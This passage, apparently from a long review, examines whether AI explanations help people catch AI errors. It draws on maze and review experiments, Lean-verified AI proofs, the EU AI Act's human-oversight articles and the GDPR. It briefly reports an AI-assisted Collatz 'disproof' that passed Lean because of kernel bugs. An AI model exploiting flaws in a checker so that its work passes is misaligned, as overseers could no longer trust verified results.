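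The conclusion is also broader than the evidence. An explanation can improve a person's judgment without producing synergy, which requires the person and the AI together to perform better than the AI alone. Biran and McKeown's justifications helped people decide which stock-price predictions were accurate, yet the table lists them as a failure. An explanation might also help by adding information, such as a guideline the doctor had forgotten, that makes a tear seem more or less likely without proving whether there is one. Fok and Weld partly allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree. The safest version of their claim is that checkable explanations are by far the most likely to produce synergy.

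### Mazes and certificates

In their central example, an AI says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can believe the answer, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. She has to search the maze herself only if it does, so the two together can outperform either one alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

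Fok and Weld compare the drawn path to a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that makes the answer to a hard problem quick to check. One such problem is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. There are about 3.5 billion ways to colour 20 points, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once. Checking a path through a maze is likewise much easier for a person than finding one, although mazes are not hard in the technical sense, since a computer can solve even a big one quickly.

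This kind of check can easily confirm that something is present, but not that it is absent. A legal path proves that the maze has a solution, but an illegal one leaves the question open because another route may exist. The same applies to knee scans. If the AI directs the doctor to a visible break in the fibres, she can confirm "torn" from one image, but to confirm "intact" she would have to look through all the images. In a clinic where most knees are intact, the explanation would therefore save her little work on most patients.

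Small changes to the question can also remove the benefit. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. A path to one exit shows that the exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest. They conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would produce synergy. The reader would still have to trust that each path is the shortest, because she can't see that from the drawing.

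### When people bother to check

People may not check an answer even when checking is easy. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied this with 731 crowdworkers who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the worker had to pick the real one. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The AI's suggestions were right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Whenever a suggestion was wrong, the accompanying path crossed a wall. After practising with feedback, workers completed 30 mazes without it, six of them with wrong suggestions. Workers given hard mazes completed half as many.

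| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze size, and whether the AI drew its path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance in hard mazes only |
| Path drawn on the maze or written as directions ("left, up, right") | 340, half of them from the first comparison | More overreliance with written directions, in medium and hard mazes |
| How plainly the path showed the AI's mistake | 286, all but 31 from the earlier comparisons | Least overreliance when the mistake was most obvious |
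| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| A choice between full pay without the path and less pay with it | 76 | People gave up more pay for the path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for drawn paths than for written ones |

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by how people weigh effort against benefit. A person can solve the maze, check the AI's path, or accept the suggestion, which takes no effort. In an easy maze, solving is about as quick as checking, so showing the path does little to reduce overreliance. In a hard maze, solving is slow but following a line is still fairly quick, so people have more reason to check. Written directions are slower to check because the reader has to trace them onto the maze step by step. In exploratory analyses, people who got written directions overrelied on the AI about as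 much as people who got no explanation.

Reviewers gain less from checking when the AI makes fewer errors, as in Yin and colleagues' model. People may therefore stop reading explanations they used to check as the AI improves, unless the explanations also become easier to check.

The evidence for the account is good but has gaps. The researchers had also predicted less overreliance in medium mazes but found no clear difference there. On the scale of their statistical model, which does not convert directly into percentage points, the estimated reduction was 0.92 in medium mazes (95 percent interval −0.31 to 2.08) and 1.74 in hard ones (0.89 to 2.76). So the account predicts the direction of the effect but not how hard a task has to be for the effect to appear. The researchers also recruited the people who got written directions separately, after the first comparison, so participants were not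 randomly assigned to the kind of path they saw.

The most striking result was that nobody accepted a wrong suggestion in the version where the path turned blue after crossing a wall. But that group had only 15 members, who saw three wrong suggestions each, and the blue line effectively marked the AI's suggestion as wrong. An AI that could mark its own mistakes this reliably could probably avoid making them.

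Fok and Weld count the maze experiment among their five cases of synergy, but the accuracy gain that Vasconcelos and colleagues report is over people who saw the AI's suggestion without a path. This doesn't show that the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone. The gain also comes from an exploratory analysis.

### Faithful, plausible and verifiable

An explanation can be faithful, plausible or verifiable without being either of the other two.

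A printout of the thousands of weights in a large linear model is a perfectly faithful explanation, because the model only multiplies its inputs by those weights and adds the results. But hardly anyone would find it persuasive, and a doctor could not use it to check the model's conclusion about a knee.

A fluent paragraph about "disrupted fibres consistent with a tear" can sound plausible without helping a doctor check the AI's answer. If a language model wrote it after the answer was given, and it names no image or location, it doesn't show how the AI decided or where the doctor could look.

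An explanation can be verifiable without being faithful. Suppose an AI guesses a maze's exit from the general look of the maze, and a separate program then draws a route to that exit. The route isn't how the AI reached its answer, and it may look wrong, perhaps because it first heads away from the exit and doubles back twice. If it crosses no walls, it still proves the answer right. Fok and Weld point out that people do something similar when they reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. They consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision.

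Explanations in the same format can differ in whether people can check them. Fok and Weld compare two answers that an AI supports by highlighting text. When asked where Albert Einstein was born, the AI answers Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, so a reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. When asked whether a film review is positive, the AI answers yes and highlights praise for the special effects and the theme. But the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. A person can discover this only by reading the whole review, which is the task she wanted help with.

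The explanation in the film review example is plausible but wrong. Fok and Weld think such explanations are common enough that an AI's errors rarely show in its explanations. The maze experiment excluded them by pairing every wrong suggestion with a visible fault, so its results probably overstate how well people would do with ordinary explanations.

An answer can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a smudge outside the lung. The doctor has good reason to be suspicious, but the patient may still have cancer. If the doctor rejects the diagnosis because the explanation is bad, she may be overturning a correct one. To avoid that mistake, she has to read the scan from scratch, so the explanation saves her no time. With a very accurate AI, this may be the more damaging failure, since nearly all the answers that come with bad explanations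 could be correct.

### Two definitions of appropriate reliance

The usual definition of appropriate reliance, which Vasconcelos and colleagues follow, depends on whether the AI's answer turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call this definition outcome-graded. They prefer a strategy-graded definition, under which a person relies appropriately if she accepts the AI's answer when she can expect it to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise.

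In their example, a person who has been right 60 percent of the time on a task works with an AI that has been right 99.999 percent of the time. Unsure of the answer, she follows the AI, and this time it is wrong. Grading by outcome counts this as overreliance, although following the AI was the only sensible choice. They also describe two loan applicants with identical files. The AI predicts that both will repay, but only one does. Graded by outcome, the loan officer should have trusted one prediction and distrusted the other, though nothing distinguished them. Guo and colleagues object on the same basis that the usual count treats sensible decisions as errors.

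Teams with perfect outcome-graded reliance can also perform very differently. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake each sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time but gives perfectly checkable explanations. Both accept its right answers and sort the other images themselves. Avery, who is 80 percent accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent with the AI. Blake, who is 50 percent accurate alone, reaches 55 percent, 27 points below Avery.

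Strategy grading is difficult in its own way because the expected accuracy depends on what the person knows. If she relies only on past records, she will always follow the same party, and synergy is impossible. She does better if she also knows which kinds of case the AI handles badly, just as photographers know to override automatic exposure in snow. If she knows that the AI rarely raises false alarms, she can accept its positive answers and examine only the negative ones. An experimenter who grades strategies has to decide which of these things the person should have known.

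Outcome grading seems more useful than strategy grading for judging an explanation, though strategy grading seems fairer for judging a person's choice. Over hundreds of cases, luck averages out, and the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones shows whether the explanation helps them tell the two apart. Some researchers now measure this as "error verifiability". Under strategy grading, a reviewer who approves everything from the 99.999 percent accurate AI would get a perfect grade, even though she would let through about 100 errors in ten million cases.

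### Chance and values

Explanations can't remove the limit on how accurately human behaviour can be predicted. If 100 defendants have identical court files and 30 of them will be arrested again, anyone working from the files can do no better than predict "no" for all of them and be right 70 times. An explanation might let a judge confirm that the AI used the correct age and number of past convictions, or that the 30 percent rate matches the records, but it can't show her which 30 people will be arrested. The theory predicts that explanations will not produce synergy here, and the experiments on pretrial detention, lending and reoffending in Fok and Weld's table are all consistent with that.

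Chance limits the AI as much as the judge, though, so it does not rule out synergy. If the judge learns in court that a defendant has just found a job, and the explanation shows that the AI did not take employment into account, she may be right to adjust the AI's prediction. She has not verified anything and could still be wrong about this defendant, but such adjustments might improve her accuracy over many cases.

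For value judgments, Fok and Weld draw on research into group problem solving by the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues, who distinguished intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from judgmental ones, which depend on evaluation or taste. On an intellective task such as a mathematical puzzle, a group needs only one member with the right answer, if that member can demonstrate it and the others know enough to recognise it. On a judgmental task, the group can only aim for agreement. Many real decisions involve both. Whether a 70-year-old should have her ligament repaired depends on checkable facts, such as the success rate at her age, and on how much she minds giving up tennis. If an explanation separates the facts from her preferences, her surgeon can check the facts and discuss the preferences with her.

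### Proofs that software checks

Mathematics is the most favourable case for the theory, and in 2026 it became a practical one. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematics so precisely that a core program, the kernel, can check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to write a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The Lean version took 24 days and has about 43.1 million lines, far more than anyone will read. The work exposed many small errors in the published arguments and 34 more serious departures that the team had to resolve. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues,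 describes one published argument, concerning the Unbalanced Group Theorem, that they had to replace with a different one.

Software now does the laborious part of checking, but a person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. In a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one participant noted that an existing formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups covered only half of the theorem, because it left out the claim that all the groups on the list are simple. Lean's kernel would still accept a correct proof of that incomplete statement.

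When software checks a proof, how much work is left for a person depends on the theorem's statement and hardly at all on the proof's length. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presents a Lean proof of 13 million lines, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A comparison program also confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's main public library.

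OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists was much harder to check in this respect. The theory, which underlies physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces, is difficult even to define precisely. As Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a computer can check whether the proof is valid, but the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the five physicists who reviewed the work wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They did not need to master the accompanying 1,147-page written proof to do this, and according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they did not claim to understand it fully.

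Experts can still disagree about what a valid theorem achieves, and a proof-checking kernel cannot settle that kind of dispute. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit accepts that OpenAI has an existence proof but objects to the company's description of it as part of a Millennium Prize problem. He points out that the official description of the problem excludes this type of existence proof unless it comes with further results, which he says OpenAI has not supplied.

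The proof people read may also differ from the proof the software checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's paper on the equations of fluid flow with its Lean code and finds that an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of the paper is stronger than the corresponding one in the code. The Lean proof therefore does not guarantee the written one. Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So mathematicians can rely on the theorem even though the text meant to explain it remains unchecked.

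The checker is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a flaw in its kernel. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report, according to the account skybrian reposted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separately written checker did not have this flaw, but according to Lean's release note (2026), it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both. Running several independent checkers makes such a failure less likely but does not rule it out.

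These cases support Fok and Weld on the main point, since people can know that an answer is right without a faithful or even understandable account of how the AI found it. They also show that checking answers this way depends heavily on an exact definition of a correct answer. Mathematicians can define a simple group exactly, but nobody has written an exact definition of a torn ligament on a blurred scan.

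### Beyond the single decision

Fok and Weld's argument is about one isolated decision, and they accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's abilities better over time. If a doctor reads scans with an AI every day and the overlay keeps landing on metal screws from earlier operations, she may learn to distrust the AI on patients who have had surgery. She still can't verify an answer from a single overlay, but she can learn from many of them when to look harder. This works only if the overlays are faithful, because unfaithful ones would lead her to watch for weaknesses the AI doesn't have. Experiments are needed to show how well people learn such lessons, particularly when nobody tells them which answers were right.

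Faithfulness also matters to people who judge the system as a whole. A bank's model might predict defaults accurately while relying on applicants' ethnicity. Checking its predictions one at a time would never reveal this, since each could be correct. Auditors and developers who want to repair the model need to know what it actually used. Fok and Weld exclude these uses from their argument and think explanations may be more useful for them than for individual decisions.

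Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, are more critical of post-hoc explanations that use a second, simpler model to explain the first. If the second model matched the first exactly, they argue, the first would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining, so any such explanation must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They grant that these tools are useful for debugging. For everything else, they want domain experts to test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify systems on that basis. This verifies the system as a whole rather than a particular answer, as Fok and Weld's verification does. A certificate that an AI reads 95 percent of knee images correctly would give a hospital good reason to buy it, but the doctor would still need another way to find the 5 percent it gets wrong.

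## What laws and users ask of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, gives a human overseer the job of catching an AI's errors. For "high-risk" systems, the law lists what the overseer must be able to do and what information the system's maker must supply. It also gives some people affected by AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex I lists EU product laws. AI in a product covered by one of these laws is high-risk if it affects safety and the product needs an independent assessment. Software that reads knee scans would normally be high-risk under Annex I, because the list includes the law on medical devices.

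### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text of the oversight rule, with five abilities that a system's design must make possible.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for the doctor reading knee scans |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults | She knows that it does badly on blurred scans |
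| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she may be tempted to accept "torn" without looking |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "80 percent" means the chance of a tear or the system's usual accuracy |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can record "intact" when the AI answers "torn" |
| Stop the system | She can halt it safely if it starts to malfunction |

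This duty falls on the provider, the company that supplies the system. Another article requires the deployer, here the hospital, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

Knowing about automation bias also doesn't guarantee that people will resist it. Article 14 mentions over-reliance on AI but not under-reliance, which was the bigger problem for the radiologists in Campagner and colleagues' knee data. A hospital that carefully followed Article 14 and taught its radiologists to be suspicious of AI could therefore get worse readings.

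The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would wrongly confirm 20 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 percent, but if the same misleading display causes both mistakes, the figure could be close to 20 percent. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work, where a false match may lead to someone being detained.

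The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the system's instructions to give its purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could lower that accuracy. If the doctor reads that the AI does worse on patients with metal screws in the knee, she knows which scans to examine most closely. But she can't tell from the instructions whether the AI is right about the scan in front of her. The provider must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the article does not expressly require an explanation with every answer.

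### The right to an explanation, and when the duties start

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most Annex III systems but not systems that are high-risk only under Annex I. For example, a job applicant rejected after an AI ranking could ask for an explanation, but a patient whose knee scan was misread by AI usually could not.

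In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties in Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reason was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where duties for Annex I products can be limited because product law already protects people equally well.

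A company that sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private clinic could therefore buy a system for reading knee images in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

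The same amendment weakened a duty that had applied since February 2025. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), explains that organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level. This matters for oversight because Article 14 is of little use if the people overseeing an AI system don't understand it.

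It is doubtful whether anyone can yet enforce the right to an explanation in Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment left the Act's general starting date at 2 August 2026, and the exceptions in *Article 113* do not include Article 86, so on a plain reading the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those start in December 2027. The exemption for older systems also refers to the whole Act, not just the oversight duties. A court may have to decide the question.

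### The data-protection route

People in the EU also have older rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

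In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on how companies must explain automated decisions to the people affected, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She wanted to know how the check worked. The court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in terms she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court,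 which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

An organisation might escape the GDPR rules by having an employee approve each automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in *SCHUFA*, ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. European data-protection authorities also hold that token human involvement doesn't count. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI's output, but it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it.

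### The overseer and the person affected

Suppose a bank's AI recommends refusing a loan and adds that it would have recommended approval if the applicant earned 300 euros more a month. The applicant can compare this with her payslips and may discover that the bank used last year's salary. The loan officer, who has only the bank's file, learns that the case was close, but not whether the applicant will repay. Knowing that the AI tends to underrate people who have recently changed jobs would help the officer more.

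The officer needs help before the decision is final, and quickly, because she has other files to read. The applicant usually sees an explanation afterwards. She has one case, a strong reason to study it, and knowledge of her own life that neither the officer nor the AI has. She can therefore contest the decision with new information, which an explanation computed from the bank's file cannot provide.

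The loan officer and the applicant also differ in how much they need a faithful explanation. The officer can use any explanation that lets her check the AI's answer, even if the AI reached it in another way. But if the AI refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode and the bank tells the applicant that her income was too low, she will spend her appeal arguing about the wrong thing. This is why the words "actually applied" in the court's ruling are important. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under the article must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. A bank could fully meet that standard without making its loan officers any better at spotting the AI's errors.

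### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some try to make the official's contribution meaningful, for example through explanations or training. Green argues that these policies assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and cites evidence that people often can't and that explanations haven't reliably helped.

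He also thinks the rules do harm. A government can defend a poor algorithm by pointing out that an official has the last word. If it then fails, the official may take the blame, although the vendor and the managers who bought the algorithm had more control over what happened. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

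This could happen under Article 14. For example, a hospital might give a doctor one minute per scan to check an AI that is wrong once in a hundred scans. She would almost certainly miss some errors. If a patient sued, the hospital could reply that she had the instructions, a warning about automation bias and an override button.

Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review and reject the plan.

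This proposal is more convincing than the general claim about human ability. In Campagner and colleagues' data, the orthopedists were far better than the radiologists at judging who was right when they disagreed with the AI. If that result holds up on more images, some people can oversee some systems quite well. But nobody could have known which group would do well without testing them, and Article 14 does not require such a test.

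### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

One reply to Green is that oversight can serve other purposes even if it does not make decisions more accurate. It can provide accountability, because a named person has to answer for a decision and can stop it. It can make decisions contestable, because someone refused a loan can bring new facts to a person who can change the outcome. It may also make decisions more legitimate. Many people think a machine alone should not send anyone to prison, even if it would make fewer mistakes than a judge.

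An overseer who approves everything serves none of these purposes. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI's confident recommendation. The issue is whether the hospital could show, six months later, what she saw, what confidence score the system displayed and which version of the model she was using. Records of these details would make her answerable for her decision. They would also protect her from unfair blame, since they could show that she had no realistic chance of noticing an error.

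Accuracy also matters when oversight serves the other purposes. If human review of every case makes decisions worse, the people who receive the extra wrong decisions are harmed so that everyone else can feel reassured. A different arrangement can sometimes avoid this harm. In an invented example, a bank refuses 1,000 loans, 10 of them wrongly, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of wrong refusals but also overturns 5 percent of right ones. If she reviews all 1,000, she corrects 8 mistakes and makes about 50 new ones. If she reviews only appeals, and all 10 wrongly refused applicants appeal along with 40 others, she still corrects 8 mistakes but makes only 2 new ones.

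Appeals work so well here because errors are much more common among the cases she sees, at 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 100. In practice many people with a good case never appeal, and nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour. But even if only 5 of the 10 appealed, she would correct 4 mistakes and make 2. An explanation that helps applicants recognise a wrong refusal could therefore improve accuracy even if it doesn't improve the reviewer's judgment, because more of the wrong refusals would reach her. This would not work for the knee scan, because the doctor has to decide before the patient knows anything is wrong.

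### What users say they want

Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reports an online survey of students on online degree courses. The 179 valid responses concerned AI systems that make personal recommendations. Drzyzga had presented the paper at a conference in 2023, so the answers were at least three years old when it was published in 2026.

Respondents rated 12 features from 1 to 5, six about explanation and six about control. An explanation of which criteria led to the result had the highest median, 5. Ten features had a median of 4, including being told what data the system uses, being able to add information and being able to ask follow-up questions. The remaining feature, that the result should match the user's self-assessment, had a neutral median of 3. Ratings varied widely for many of the features.

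These results are hard to use in design because the respondents had no actual system to try and did not have to trade one feature for another, so they could call nearly everything important. They were also rating recommendations about themselves, so their position was closer to a loan applicant's than a loan officer's.

Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, gathered more specific answers in six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals. Between 20 and 29 people attended each session, including health professionals, software developers, patients and medical students. In one workshop, participants sorted possible transparency measures into essential, useful and accessory. The ability to request human review of an automated decision ranked first, with 84 percent calling it essential and nobody calling it accessory. Explaining the main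 factors behind a result, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence were each rated essential by 68 percent.

The participants also rated how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in five situations. On a ten-point scale, their ratings averaged roughly 6.5 for a public information tool and above 7.7 for treatment recommendations. The researchers then briefed them for up to 20 minutes on explanation methods and their limits, and asked again. The averages moved by at most 0.25 points, far less than the differences between participants. These changes are too small to support Bjelogrlic and colleagues' remark that people wanted more transparency as their technical understanding grew.

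People can want transparency without having a clear idea of what it would do for them. At the first workshop, 13 of 29 respondents had never heard of AI transparency, yet 25 of the 29 rated it important or very important. They ranked the measures under instructions to ignore feasibility, and their enthusiasm weakened once they saw concrete proposals. They doubted that hospitals could guarantee contact with a human in the highest-stakes situations, where they had asked for the most transparency. They also rejected a proposal to record the AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan, although it would be hard to hold anyone accountable later without a record of this kind.

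Bjelogrlic and colleagues acknowledge that these are stated preferences, not measurements of how people rely on AI. The preferences are worth collecting because staff and patients may refuse to use a hospital's system if the hospital ignores what they want. People want human review and want to see the main factors behind a diagnosis, but this does not show that reviewers will catch errors or that seeing the factors leads to better decisions. In experiments with language-model justifications, people do not always prefer the formats that help them most.

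## Experiments with explained predictions and what they show when pooled

Most researchers who study whether explanations improve decisions use some version of the same experiment. Participants judge a series of cases whose correct answers the researchers know. One group works alone, another sees a model's prediction for each case, and a third sees the prediction with an explanation. Participants in every group make the final decision. The researchers then compare how accurate each group was and how accurate the model was on the same cases.

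Participants are randomly assigned to see the explanations or not, so a large enough difference between the second and third groups must be due to the explanations. But this control requires an artificial setting, in which the participants are often crowdworkers who earn a few dollars and a wrong answer harms nobody.

### Beer reviews and apartment prices

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight experiments on explained predictions and found that none had shown synergy. In one, people working alone spotted 51 percent of fake hotel reviews, the model 87 percent, and people with the model's help 75 percent. When a model is this much better than its users, an explanation can raise their scores just by leading them to accept more of the model's answers.

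Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's to give synergy a fair chance. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, of whom about 100 completed each version of the experiment. Some judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions. Everyone who worked with it saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was usually highlighting of the words that weighed most in the prediction for reviews, and a short written argument for the law-school questions. Participants learned the right answer after every case, and those judging reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90 percent, which they could not do by copying the AI.

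On beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone and the AI scored 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89 percent, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation scored 88 percent. People with the AI's help therefore did better than either people or the AI alone, as on the other two tasks, but the explanations did not increase the gain.

The confidence score may have been enough to produce the gain. Of the AI's eight mistakes on the 50 beer reviews, seven fell in the half where it was less confident. If a participant accepted every answer in the confident half and judged the other 25 reviews herself with her usual 82 percent accuracy, she would get 24 right in the first half and between 20 and 21 in the second, or about 89 percent overall. This is only an illustration, because the less confident half may also have been harder for people. But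 if a decent confidence score already shows people when to be careful, an explanation has to help in some other way.

The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. As a result, on beer reviews and law-school questions, their gains in accuracy when the AI was right roughly cancelled their losses when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's choice slightly improved accuracy on the cases it got wrong, perhaps because most people could recognise those mistakes without help.

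Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve. Doubting the AI helps only if the person can then find the right answer. Explanations written by a person did no better than those generated by software. In their comments, about 42 percent of participants who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5 percent mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

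Highlighted words leave out most of what a model does. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested showing people the entire model instead. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another used eight. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its prediction, but the prediction was the same for everyone on nearly all the apartments.

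People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

The more worrying result involved an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added over a million dollars for the bathrooms alone, so its prediction was much too high. People who saw the formula could in principle have worked this out, yet they tended to stay closer to the prediction than people who did not see it.

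| Experiment | People | What was different | Did seeing the formula make the error harder to correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

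Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, which may have influenced them. The fourth experiment dropped that step and the harm remained, so the guess can't be the whole explanation. The third experiment is an early hint in favour of cognitive forcing, an interface rule that makes people think before they can accept advice. But it also differed from the first two in other ways and used a separate sample of participants.

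These experiments tested laypeople on one formula, and the main result depends on two very unusual apartments. They are still good evidence that a faithful explanation can contain everything people need to find an error without prompting them to look for it.

The later maze experiment showed that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make errors easy to see, so not every kind of explanation fails as highlighted words did. The older result has so far held up, however, for explanations written by language models. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 24.6 percent of visual reasoning puzzles on their own and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent with an AI's predictions. Adding written explanations, heatmaps or probabilities made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong, people who had read a language model's explanation reached the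 right answer 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for people who saw the AI's probabilities.

### The average over many experiments

The result of a single experiment can be peculiar to its task or participants. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) therefore pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only papers that reported how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together.

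The experiments measured performance in different units, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. For example, if individual scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around the average, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 percentage points.

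| Comparison | Average *g* | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better, where people were stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Against the better, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Against the better, choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
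| Against the better, creating something such as a text | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

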